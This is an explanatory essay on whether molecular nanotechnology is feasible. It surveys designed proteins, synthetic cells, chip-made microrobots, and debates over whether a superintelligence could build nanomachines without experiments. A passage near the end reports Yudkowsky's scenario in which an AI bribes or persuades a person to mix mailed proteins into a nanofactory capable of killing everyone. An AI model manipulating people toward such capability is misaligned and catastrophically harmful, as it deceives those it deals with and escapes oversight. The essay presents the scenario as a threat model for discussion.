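To show that the route was feasible, Drexler matched the parts of ordinary machines with molecules that already do the same jobs. Collagen can serve as a cable, a single chemical bond as a bearing, and the rotating motor that propels a bacterium as an engine. He thought a sceptic would have to argue that protein design would never work, that proteins can't form complex machines, or that protein machines can't build anything better. He warned against underestimating the effort but wrote that "the path seems clear". Forty-five years later, there is strong evidence that proteins can be designed, but very little evidence for the later steps.

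### Designing the proteins

In 1981, chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that protein designers wouldn't need to. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. He also reasoned that natural proteins are unusually hard to predict. Evolution doesn't select for predictable folding, so harmful mutations build up until a protein is only just stable enough.

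He was right about this step. Researchers can now routinely design proteins that fold as intended and stick to a chosen target, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design* (2026). The institute is part of the University of Washington, where the Nobel laureate David Baker works.

The next table shows how many designs researchers had to test. The binding results come from *BoltzGen* and from Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026), which describes the program Proteina-Complexa. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* covers a competition between teams from 42 countries. The enzyme results come from the Institute for Protein Design's *Introducing RFdiffusion2* and from an outside expert who spoke to Chemistry World.

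| Task | Designs tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bind strongly to 9 unfamiliar targets (BoltzGen) | 15 or fewer per target | 6 of 9 targets |
| Bind to 127 targets (Proteina-Complexa) | over 1 million in total | 86 of 127 targets |
| Make engineered immune cells multiply when they meet a target (competition) | 12,000 | 707 designs, or 6 percent |
| Speed up 5 chemical reactions (RFdiffusion2) | under 100 per reaction | all 5 reactions |
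| Speed up a reaction very efficiently (expert's estimate) | not stated | about 1 percent of designs |

Success rates are much higher per target than per design because a target counts as a success if even one design works. Skill also matters a good deal. In the competition, teams' success rates per design ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent.

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only need to stick to something. For years, enzymes designed by computer rarely worked well. *Generative AI for Enzyme Design and Biocatalysis* (2026) suggests that designers concentrated on the few atoms that touch the reacting molecule and neglected the electric fields and motions of the rest of the protein.

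A designed enzyme can have the right shape and still work far more slowly than a natural one. Baker's team tested more than 300 designs for one family of enzymes, the serine hydrolases. The structures it examined matched its computer models to within 0.1 nanometres, according to the Baker Lab's *Computational design of serine hydrolases*. Yet these enzymes each processed between 0.001 and 0.1 molecules a second, at least a thousand times fewer than the 100 to 100,000 that natural ones process, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes*.

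Newer designs have closed much of this gap for some reactions. Rohith Krishna, who helped develop RFdiffusion2, told Chemistry World that its zinc enzymes fall within the range of natural enzymes, though far from the best. Another group designed an enzyme that processes 30 molecules a second in a reaction with no natural counterpart. In October 2026, UW Medicine announced a program that outperforms its predecessors on difficult problems (*Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*). Chemists in Manchester have tested AI-designed enzymes for a key step in making the HIV drug lenacapavir, according to the University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough*.

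Engineers could still design a complicated machine if only 1 percent of their designs for each part worked. Suppose the machine has 50 new parts. A laboratory that could test each part separately would need about 5,000 designs, fewer than the competition tested. But if it could test three of the parts only together, just one combination in a million would work. How easily engineers can test parts separately may therefore matter more than the success rate.

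### Moving parts in water

Engineers can also build with DNA, which is easier to design with because each of its four bases normally pairs with only one other. DNA origami uses short strands to hold a long one in a folded shape. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* mentions spheres, cubes and flasks made this way, and a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice.

Chemists have made moving machines out of smaller molecules too. "Nanocars" with four carbon-ball wheels have reached 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, one would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger. A British team built an arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side and leaves it on the other.

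That arm comes closest to Drexler's second step. But it moves in response to changes in its surroundings, such as the acidity of the liquid, so all the arms in a flask would make the same movement at once. To build a varied object, a machine would have to put different pieces in different places when instructed. The ribosome avoids this problem by adding every piece to the end of one chain, which then folds. None of the artificial machines on titotal's list can do this.

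Soft materials also make precise positioning harder. Drexler expected thermal vibration in typical molecular structures to be a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, which would let protein tools work with atomic precision. By a rough estimate, the tip of a solid protein arm 20 nanometres long and 10 nanometres thick, fixed at one end, would jitter by about 0.15 nanometres at room temperature, the full distance between two bonded carbon atoms. This assumes a stiffness of 1 gigapascal, which is reasonable for protein. A diamond arm of the same shape would jitter by about 0.005 nanometres.

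Halving the protein arm's length would bring the jitter below 0.1 nanometres, so short, thick protein tools might be steady enough for some reactions. Enzymes have no arm and instead wrap around the molecule they work on. CBN's microscope reduces vibration by working close to absolute zero, but protein machines can't do this because they need liquid water.

### Whether soft machines can build stiff ones

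The step from proteins to stiff solids has the least evidence behind it. titotal accepts that biological machines might provide better tools, but asks how they would solve the underlying chemistry, such as keeping two tools from sticking together. He also doubts that a "wiggly" biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope. CBN's experiments give this doubt some support, since the carbon-placing reactions that work so far are done in a vacuum with such a microscope.

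In a 2023 essay, a chemistry blogger who considers grey goo unlikely argued more broadly that a machine using ordinary raw materials must pick particular molecules out of a mixture and use the energy of one reaction to drive another. In the blogger's view, both tasks require molecules that change shape as they bind, as enzymes do. Molecules that flexible shake so much at ordinary temperatures that a rigid arm couldn't use them to place anything accurately.

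According to the essay, diamond poses further problems. Adding carbon to it requires a high vacuum and chemicals reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. A microscopic machine would lose its vacuum as gas leaked in with its supplies, and without liquid inside, its parts would clump together. The machine would therefore still need enzymes, and ribosomes to make them, so its mechanical arms would have nothing useful to build except more arms.

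CBN's tools are nothing like enzymes and still place carbon reliably, which contradicts the broadest version of this argument. But chemists made the tools beforehand by ordinary methods, and large pumps maintained the vacuum. The essay's argument is much stronger against a free-living machine that has to make its own tools from air and soil.

One reader answered that the obstacles in the essay depend on one another, so a designer might avoid several at once. For example, electricity or mechanical power could cross the wall of a sealed, dry compartment, which would remove the need to let fuel molecules in. The reader also suggested using biology for rapid growth and dry machinery for valuable products such as computers. The dry machines then wouldn't have to copy themselves quickly, or perhaps at all.

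In an exchange with titotal, Yudkowsky argued that physics allows much stronger machines than biology has produced, because weak forces similar to static cling hold cells together, while a designed machine could have strong bonds throughout. He thinks evolution missed such machines because it proceeds by small mutations, which are more likely to produce another working structure when the forces involved are weak. Drexler similarly argued in 1981 that if nature had already found everything useful, bone would be a better material than graphite composite and wheels would be useless.

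titotal objected that strong bonds run along the whole backbone of every protein, and that many proteins fold up again after heat has unfolded them. He agreed that a machine with only strong bonds could survive harsher conditions, but thinks enzymes are such good chemists because they are flexible. Yudkowsky's argument explains why evolution might have overlooked stiff machines. It doesn't explain how soft ones would build them.

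Mistakes are another difficulty. Drexler pointed out that if a builder checks its work, the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. A builder that misplaced one piece in 100 and overlooked one mistake in 1,000 would leave one error in 100,000 pieces. Some cells copy their DNA with about one error in 100 billion letters. Cells can also cut a wrong letter out of DNA, whereas the blogger knows of no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures.

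Much of the disagreement is about diamond in particular. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Kokotajlo put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible even in principle at about 80 percent, and titotal put it at 10 percent or less. When they allowed any material, both were at least 95 percent confident, but Kokotajlo meant a programmable factory dramatically more capable than ordinary life, while titotal meant something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria, and had no idea how much more. Kokotajlo also guessed that a very powerful nanofactory had a 50 percent chance of actually appearing, but one made of diamondoid only about 5 percent.

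### Building a cell from parts

Builders who mainly wanted fast copying could give up stiff materials and design new cells instead. In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues announced SpudCell, the first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle, according to the University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). Eisberg's *SpudCell* (2026) describes it as a fatty bubble filled with nonliving ingredients, including a genome of 90,000 base pairs. The cell feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides.

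Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no other artificial cell made of biological components that had come as far as SpudCell (*For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, 2026). But SpudCell isn't alive. It has no defences and no good way of getting rid of waste, and it needs a constant supply of food and ribosomes.

The ribosomes come from *E. coli*, because SpudCell has no genes for making its own. After five rounds of division the cells falter, and the team doesn't know exactly why. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) describes two possible causes. The bioengineer Michael Jewett suspects that growth and division spread the ribosomes too thinly. The cells may also inherit incomplete sets of genes, because their genome is several separate pieces of DNA and they divide crudely, by crowding proteins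 onto the membrane until it splits. Only about 30 percent of the cells still have the full genome after five rounds.

The lost genes alone might not stop SpudCell from multiplying. If the loss is steady, each new cell has about a 79 percent chance of inheriting a full set from a complete parent, since 0.79 to the fifth power is about 0.3. Each complete cell would then leave about 1.6 complete cells on average, so their number would keep growing. A much more serious problem is that SpudCell can't make its own ribosomes, so it can multiply only as fast as somebody supplies them. Adamala thinks ribosomes may be the hardest part to build from scratch, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. Jewett considers full self-copying "pretty far away".

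Researchers have got further by starting with a living cell and removing genes. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes, makes its own ribosomes and reproduces in a rich broth. In March 2026, researchers simulated its entire cycle of growth and division, tracking every gene and ribosome in three dimensions, as ScienceBlog reports. One run can stand in for hundreds of experiments, says Zan Luthey-Schulten, the chemist who leads the work. But her team refined the model by repeatedly checking it against real experiments, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). A newly designed cell would have no such experimental record.

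AI can also write whole genomes, though so far only very small ones. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used it to write working genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. These viruses use their hosts' ribosomes and nearly everything else, so their genomes can leave out most of the genes a free-living cell needs.

An engineer in a hurry would probably start with a living bacterium, because it already has working ribosomes. Jewett says his laboratory's test for contaminated water, however, uses biological machinery without cells because it has to work only once. Starting with a living cell is faster, but the product keeps life's limits on heat, dryness and materials.

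### Robots grown from insects

Biology might still speed up the arrival of large machines. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, one reader proposed insect-sized creatures with AI-designed DNA that would multiply as quickly as fruit flies. They would then merge and rebuild themselves into large "biorobots", much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the biorobots would build ordinary mines and factories.

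The proposal starts with 1,000 creatures of one milligram each, or one gram in total, and aims for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each, or 10¹² kilograms in total. Total mass must grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes about 50 doublings. At two days per doubling, growth would take 100 days, as the reader calculated, and the creatures would then need some weeks to turn into robots.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out food. If each kilogram of creatures needs two kilograms of feed, the whole programme would use 2 billion tonnes, and half of that would have to arrive in the last two days. A billion tonnes is about a third of the world's yearly cereal harvest. If the creatures could eat only cereals, and got every grain as farmers harvested it, they would reach their target after about eleven months instead of 100 days. Creatures that could digest wood and leaves would have hundreds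 of times as much food, but somebody would have to collect it or the creatures would have to spread out to find it.

David Manheim, another participant, doubted that anyone could design such creatures before superintelligence. He argued that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity, and that there is no guarantee any of them would work. He expected an accurate enough simulator of biology to come after superintelligence too, because building one would require so much understanding.

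The proposer replied that existing organisms prove much of the concept, which isn't true of dry nanotechnology. Near-human AIs might be enough if they had plenty of computing power and time to think. Manheim conceded that the idea wasn't a silly extrapolation from those premises, but he rejected them.

Tom Davidson raised more specific problems. He asked whether metamorphosis, which changes the form of a single animal, had ever combined separate animals. A 100-kilogram robot would need 100 million of the proposed creatures. The nearest natural example may be a slime mould, which falls far short of a machine that can work in a mine. When food runs out, up to about 100,000 of its single cells crawl together and form a slug a few millimetres long.

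Davidson also doubted that merging small animals would get around the slower breeding of larger, more sophisticated ones. Controlling the creatures was another unsolved problem. Human workers adapt to what an economy needs, but DNA might not be able to encode that much flexibility in advance, and the creatures might be unable to learn to take instructions from an AI. He still saw some chance that AIs would skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology, and he agreed that the last stage of Forethought's forecast should include both.

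## Microrobots made in chip factories

Robots grown from insects are only a proposal, but engineers already use computer-chip factories to make robots that are smaller than a grain of salt and can swim, sense and compute. The most capable one is about 17,000 times as long as Drexler's assembler would be, and about one five-thousandth of a person's height.

### A swimming computer

Groups at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced this robot in December 2025. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, similar to a single-celled paramecium. Its volume is about a ten-thousandth that of the smallest earlier robot with a programmable computer.

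Solar cells cover most of the robot's surface and supply about 100 nanowatts. (Penn Engineering's 2025 announcement, *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots*, gives 75 nanowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a smartwatch uses.) Propulsion uses about 60 nanowatts. Platinum electrodes pass a current through the surrounding liquid. The electric field pushes on charged particles, which drag the water along, and the water carries the robot with it. The robot has no moving parts, so little can break. Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots*, found that simpler robots of this type could last over a year in solution.

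The memory holds 32 instructions of 11 bits each and 16 bytes of data. With four one-byte registers, that makes 512 bits, enough for 64 characters of plain text. The designers saved space by giving the processor special instructions, such as one that measures temperature and one that repeats a movement a set number of times.

Operators program the robots with flashes of light. In one test, two robots followed different paths at the same time because each responded only to its own passcode. In another, a robot measured temperature to within about 0.2 °C and reported the result by wiggling, which the researchers decoded through a microscope. They also programmed a robot to seek warmth. It swam in an arc whenever its surroundings got colder and turned on the spot once it reached a warmer place. When they reversed the temperature difference, it swam back.

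The robot swims only 3 to 5 micrometres a second, so it needs over a minute to travel its own length, and a full turn takes between 20 minutes and an hour. Penn Engineering's figure of up to one body length per second comes from Hanson's robots, which have no computer and depend on an outside system to track them and aim light at them. Lassiter and colleagues think better circuits could make their robot up to ten times faster. That would be about a seventh of a body length per second, not the few body lengths per second they describe.

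The announcement's "penny each" is also a forecast. Lassiter and colleagues say their robots cost under $1 each and consider $0.01 realistic for mass production. Even the $1 figure looks low. They paid roughly $10,000 per square millimetre for about 100 copies of a chip, and they count over 100 robots on each copy. But only 14 robots fit in a square millimetre, so the cost works out at about $7 per robot, or $14 if half fail.

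### What limits a machine this small

Viscosity affects a microrobot's motion in water much more than a person's. Engineers compare inertia with viscosity using the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the liquid's kinematic viscosity. It is over a million for a human swimmer and about 0.002 for the Penn and Michigan robot. At that value viscosity dominates, and the robot would coast for only about 20 nanometres if its electric current stopped.

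According to the scallop theorem, a swimmer that opens and closes like a scallop's shell goes nowhere under these conditions, because the return stroke undoes the forward one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic microrobots for precision medicine*, describe robots that avoid this with a rotating corkscrew or a flexible tail. Engineers at Cornell University used tiny paddles with two hinges that bend one after the other, so that the return stroke differs from the forward one. Liu Xia reported in China's Science and Technology Daily in September 2026 that an array of 54 such paddles could pump liquid towards or away from warmer areas.

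Viscosity prevents a robot this small from coasting, but moving slowly takes little power. Pulling one through open water at 5 micrometres a second takes less than 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The Penn and Michigan robot uses hundreds of millions of times as much, because nearly all the energy goes into driving current through the liquid. Designers therefore have a lot of room to make such robots more efficient.

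Collecting power is harder. Solar power is proportional to area, so a robot half as long, wide and thick would collect about 25 nanowatts instead of 100. The processor, if it still fitted, would use up to about 15 of those. Even at the present size, the designers had to use an older type of transistor that leaks less current. These transistors are larger, which is why the memory is so small. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a newer process could provide nearly 100 times as much memory if the leakage stayed low.

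The robots also can't send messages directly to each other, so a central computer would have to read one robot's wiggles and flash instructions to another. In the Cornell array, two temperature-sensing circuits do exchange signals to keep the paddles in step, but the array is a fixed group on one device.

### Leaving the power outside

Many microrobots avoid these limits by having no computer or power supply, and external magnets move and steer them. Li and colleagues describe a corkscrew 135 micrometres long that swims at about 3 millimetres a second in water, at least 600 times as fast as the Penn and Michigan robot. In blood flowing at 5.6 millimetres a second, it advanced upstream at 0.5 millimetres a second.

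*Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger device for delivering drugs. It is a gelatin ball 1.69 millimetres across, slightly too big for the usual definition of a microrobot, containing a drug, magnetic particles and a metal that shows up on X-rays. Doctors would release it from a catheter and steer it with large electromagnets around the patient's head. A rapidly alternating magnetic field then heats the particles and dissolves the ball within 40 seconds. In a laboratory model of a forking blood vessel, the ball took the intended branch in more than 95 percent of tests. The team also steered it through blood vessels in the heads of live pigs.

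The University of Würzburg, a partner in the project, says human trials are the next goal. In November 2026, Atkinson reported promising animal tests of another kind of microrobot, which tumbles through blood vessels (*Scientists invent tiny robots that may dissolve blood clots 10 times faster*).

Smaller magnetic robots are harder to steer. A simulation study, *Strategies for Navigating Magnetic Microrobots in Neurovascular Networks*, found that a robot 50 micrometres across needs magnetic gradients 4 to 26 times as steep as a robot one millimetre across does. A single small robot also often can't carry enough of a drug, so *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends swarms. Giving each robot in a swarm a different job is difficult because they all sit in the same magnetic field.

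Bandari, Lee and colleagues (2025) call such devices "marionettes" in *Modular electronic microrobots with on board sensor-program steered locomotion*. Their own robots, called smartlets, are light-powered hollow cubes a millimetre wide. Each cube pushes itself across a wet surface by making gas bubbles under one of its sides. It carries a 58-bit program and can change direction when it enters a bright area.

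| Robot | Size | Speed | Memory | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn and Michigan robot | 0.34 mm long | 0.003 to 0.005 mm per second | about 500 bits | a dish of liquid |
| Smartlet | 1 mm cube | 0.8 mm per second | 58-bit program | a thin film of water |
| Magnetic corkscrew | 0.135 mm long | 3 mm per second | none | water and blood |
| Magnetic drug capsule | 1.69 mm across | 3.7 mm per second when rolling | none | model vessels and live pigs |

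The fastest robots in the table are controlled from outside, and those that control themselves work only in carefully prepared liquids. An electric current propels the Penn and Michigan robot, but it moves the robot more slowly in liquids that conduct electricity well. Body fluids conduct roughly a thousand times better than the salt solution Hanson and colleagues tested, so the same current would barely move the robot in them.

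### Why factories set the pace

The drug capsule is easy to make, because drops of a gelatin mixture set into balls when the team lets them fall into cold olive oil. Robots that compute need much more elaborate equipment. *Sustainably Grown* (2022) notes that all current microelectronics and most microrobots rely heavily on lithography, which uses light to print patterns on a surface. A commercial chip factory makes the circuits for the Penn and Michigan robot. Researchers then thin the chip, add the electrodes and etch away the silicon between the robots to release them. About half of the robots work.

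A standard silicon wafer 300 millimetres across has room for up to 990,000 of these robots, ignoring the gaps between them. If half of them work, two wafers would yield almost a million, with a total weight of about 8 grams. At the forecast price of a penny each, the working robots from one wafer would sell for nearly $5,000, so that price is possible if processing a wafer costs less than that.

A superintelligence could probably improve the robots quickly, because the same factories can make many different chips. It could also use older factories that don't make the most advanced AI chips, so it would lose little computing power by switching them to microrobots.

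But better robots wouldn't make the factory any bigger. A plant that processed 10,000 wafers a month and made only microrobots would produce nearly 60 billion working robots in a year, weighing about half a tonne in total. The next year it would produce another half-tonne. By contrast, a gram of algae that doubled every day would pass half a tonne in 19 days and a tonne the day after.

Once existing chip factories are fully used, making more microrobots requires new factories, along with power supplies, ultra-pure chemicals and lithography machines. Human-scale industry makes all of these, so the number of microrobots can then grow only about as fast as that industry does. Binder's central estimate is that a robot economy would double every four to eight months.

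### What a microrobot would need to build another

No existing microrobot can make any of its own parts. The Penn and Michigan robot doesn't even have an arm. Marc Miskin, who led the Penn group, says tiny arms and legs break easily and are very hard to build.

Smartlets come closest to assembling something. Bandari and colleagues coated some sides of these cube-shaped robots to attract water and others to repel it. When one cube swam up to another, the two stuck together and moved off as a pair if their patterns matched, but didn't join if they were mismatched. This could let robots build larger robots out of modules, but every module would still be made in a clean room.

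Some of the same researchers had proposed microrobots that would still need a factory to reproduce. In McCaskill, Karnaushenko and colleagues (2023), *Microelectronic Morphogenesis*, the robot carries a recipe for its own parts, much as a cell carries DNA. A microfabrication plant uses the recipe to make the parts, and the robot's modules then assemble themselves. McCaskill and colleagues advise against trying to make such robots produce all the machinery that builds them, and regard their dependence on complex manufactured parts as a safeguard against uncontrolled spread. This dependence would also stop the robots from multiplying faster than the plant could supply parts.

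A robot that didn't need the plant would have to do the plant's work itself. Rough calculations suggest that neither energy nor time would rule this out:

- **Energy.** The Penn and Michigan robot weighs about 8 micrograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, which is probably far too low for a chip, a copy would take 0.8 joules. The robot would need about three months of constant light to collect that much, even if it did nothing else.
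- **Time.** Imagine that the robot had a pen that could draw lines 55 nanometres wide, matching the factory process that makes its circuits. Covering an area the size of its own body would take 1.3 metres of line, or three days at its top speed. Thirty layers would take three months.

Better solar cells and faster movement could greatly reduce both figures. But with today's abilities, even a self-copying microrobot would hardly multiply faster than human-scale robots might.

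The chemistry is a bigger obstacle. Chip factories use vacuum chambers, reactive gases and furnaces at around 1,000 °C. Even in a perfect vacuum, a robot-sized object at that temperature would radiate about 30 milliwatts, roughly 300,000 times the robot's power supply. Microrobots would need a different way of making circuits, perhaps from dissolved ingredients at room temperature. Cells already build themselves this way, but they don't make silicon electronics. *Sustainably Grown* sets the goal of growing robots as cheaply as plants and bacteria. Mechanosynthesis might also work, but a microrobot that used it to copy itself would already be a kind of molecular nanotechnology.

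The robots' instructions would also take up space. The genome of the synthetic cell SpudCell holds 180,000 bits, about 350 times as much as the Penn and Michigan robot can store. Storage is a smaller problem than the chemistry, because an outside computer could send the instructions a few at a time.

As a compromise, microrobots could make everything except their chips. A smartlet's chip takes up less than a thousandth of the cube's volume, and one wafer could provide about 3.6 million of them. A thousand wafers would be enough for 1,000 smartlets to double in number nearly 22 times. If each smartlet could build the rest of a new one in a day, they would use up these chips in about three weeks. There would then be 3.6 billion smartlets, but they would fill only 3.6 cubic metres, and the next doubling would need another 1,000 wafers.

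## How much superintelligence could do without experiments

Someone has to work out how to build the first nanofactory or self-copying microrobot before anyone can mass-produce them. A fast AI could shorten the thinking, but it would wait as long as a human for a furnace to heat. The date of the first molecular machine therefore depends partly on how many experiments the research needs and how many of them must wait for earlier results.

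### The case for thinking alone

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky, humanity plays the part of a superintelligence. Beings in another universe send pictures by making the stars flicker, one bit a second. Each picture, about four million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive, and humans then have ten years to study it before the next one. By the fifth picture, they know almost exactly what to expect. Much later, the humans get access to the senders' internet, read a few physics papers, solve the local version of protein folding and persuade a stranger to mix the contents of some vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, and the story mentions no failed attempts.

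Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of their data. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, moves the end of the story to Earth. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that mails back proteins. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker, where they form a first nanofactory. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone.

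His later book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves more room for failure. It accepts that a first idea for a very new and complex design is almost certain to run into trouble somewhere, but adds that engineers need only one approach to work. A companion page, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, suggests that an AI could save time by finding quicker tests, running many rough ones in parallel, combining several and untangling the results afterwards, or building faster equipment.

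The humans in the story have far more time to think than a real AI would. Half a billion years pass for them in three of the senders' days, so they think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders. An AI running 10,000 times as fast as a human, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares now assume, could do 82 years' worth of human thinking in three days.

### What data can reveal

Even a perfect reasoner needs some data. According to the story, one bit of information can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. If one design in a million works and all of them look equally promising, finding it takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Trying the designs one by one would take about half a million tests on average. The whole difference comes from choosing questions well, and a superintelligence should be much better at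 this than people are.

Such convenient experiments may not be available, though. An experiment can rule out half a million designs at once only if it measures something that half of them have in common. The data also have to be relevant. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online discussion that 10,000 geniuses could think for a billion years without learning how many fingers somebody was holding behind their back. Yudkowsky concedes the principle in his story, which says that data carry no information about anything unrelated to them.

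The disagreement is therefore about whether existing chemical measurements already contain enough information to predict reactions that nobody has tried. One participant expected a superintelligence to find patterns in the data that humans had missed. The company head thought there was little left to find, because AI has made its great advances in fields with plentiful data, and this field has very little.

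*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the general case that even a superintelligence would need experiments to build nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nanomachines have no comparable set of measured parts. On this view, somebody would have to make the parts in a first-rate laboratory, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

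### Why simulation falls short

An AI could skip an experiment if it could calculate the result. Physicists know the relevant laws, but can apply them exactly only to very small molecules. Electrons occupy orbitals, each with room for two, and an exact calculation has to include every possible arrangement. Twenty electrons, ten of each spin, can be arranged in 20 orbitals in about 34 billion ways, and doubling the number of electrons and orbitals raises that to about 2 × 10²². Each of CBN's carbon-placing tools contains hundreds of electrons.

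Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of all their arrangements. It would give exact energies if chemists knew the full formula for converting density into energy, but they have to estimate part of it. Coupled-cluster methods are usually more accurate but much slower. A machine-learned interatomic potential is trained on many calculated examples to predict energies and forces from the positions of the atoms, without modeling the electrons.

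| Method | Typical effect of doubling the system's size |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation (from 20 electrons to 40) | over 500 billion times as many arrangements |
| Coupled cluster, in its standard accurate form | 128 times as long |
| Density functional theory | 8 times as long |
| Machine-learned potential | about twice as long |

Small errors in calculated energies can greatly change predictions in chemistry. Chemists aim for errors below about 0.04 eV, but DFT errors are often several times larger. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction about 50-fold. CBN's calculations put the two bonds that compete for its carbon only 0.06 eV apart, so an ordinary error could reverse the prediction. The head of the nanotechnology company had the same problem, and said that simulations taking days or weeks rarely matched laboratory results.

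Machine learning has made approximate calculations much faster. In *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 million DFT calculations for training machine-learning models, on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about 6 billion processor-hours. Berkeley Lab, which helped to create the dataset, expects models trained on it to match DFT's accuracy about 10,000 times faster. But a model that learns from DFT also learns its errors. To reduce those errors, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more accurate calculations to train a better formula for DFT in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*. The formula reached the accuracy chemists aim for in the energies of small molecules. Neither project used measurements of molecules that a tool is pulling apart on a surface.

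Simulating moving atoms is also slow, because the simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Drexler's arm would carry out one operation every microsecond, which is a billion steps. At an assumed 100 steps a second, simulating one operation would take nearly four months. A designer could avoid most of that time by simulating just the moment when bonds break, but would still need a huge number of runs to find a failure that happens once in a million operations.

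These limits apply much less to machinery than to chemistry. If parts are stiff, fairly large and slow, their motion won't break any bonds, and a designer can use simple mechanical models that run quickly. Replies to *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* point out that engineers simulate a transistor in detail once and then treat it as a simple component in much larger circuits. An AI could do the same with molecular parts. People have already improved some of Drexler's designs by thought alone. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a later design for an arm like his needed 2,596 atoms instead of millions, though nobody has built either arm.

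The same replies quote a passage from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* about the strength of steel. Engineers measure it by pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics, and then use the result to design any number of bridges. This supports both sides, since a few measurements can be enough for many designs, but they are still necessary.

A design that depends on many untested predictions also needs each one to be very reliable. If it depended on 1,000 independent predictions, each 99 percent likely to be right, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working. If each were 99.9 percent likely to be right, the chance would be about 37 percent. One reply is that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than people and would add spare parts and safety margins, as bridge builders do. Spare parts and margins would help with many kinds of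 error, but not if every copy of a tool relied on the same reaction and that reaction didn't work.

### The lesson of protein folding

Yudkowsky's best evidence is that sceptics have been wrong about this kind of problem before. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold. He thought it could, at least for proteins chosen to be predictable, and considered this the hardest step towards nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2, an AI far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. He thinks the arguments against designing nanomachines without experiments would also have ruled out AlphaFold.

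AlphaFold, however, learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that had been measured in laboratory experiments over about half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. The success rates in CBN's main papers cover about 740 attempts, nearly all with two kinds of tool on one material. AlphaFold does show that an AI can learn more from a large body of measurements than most experts expected, but for mechanosynthesis, somebody would first have to collect the measurements or find a way to manage with far fewer.

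Yudkowsky correctly predicted what computers could learn, but he was much too optimistic about what engineers would build. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes his 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

### The argument between titotal and Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo and titotal argued about this in 2023, in the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Kokotajlo largely accepted titotal's estimate that human scientists would need at least 60 years at the current rate of research, but asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years.

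| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is some self-copying system better than existing life possible, in any material? | 95% | above 95% |
| If so, could a galaxy of superintelligences build it in a million years? | "of course" | almost certain |
| Could a million superintelligences build it in a few years? | about 50% | probably not |
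| What would slow them down most? | experimental data or computing power | experiments |

In the second row, Kokotajlo had a more capable system in mind than titotal did. titotal's figure for diamondoid was low because the process has many steps, and a single unworkable one would stop it. The published simulations had already shown some possible failures, such as tools fusing when they meet.

Kokotajlo took a galaxy's worth of computing, experiments and insight as an upper limit. If that would be enough, the question is how much less would do, and he thought people should spread their estimates over many powers of ten. Human research clearly hadn't been enough, but a million superintelligences could do many times more of it. He admitted he had made up his 50 percent figure and suspected titotal had made up his numbers too.

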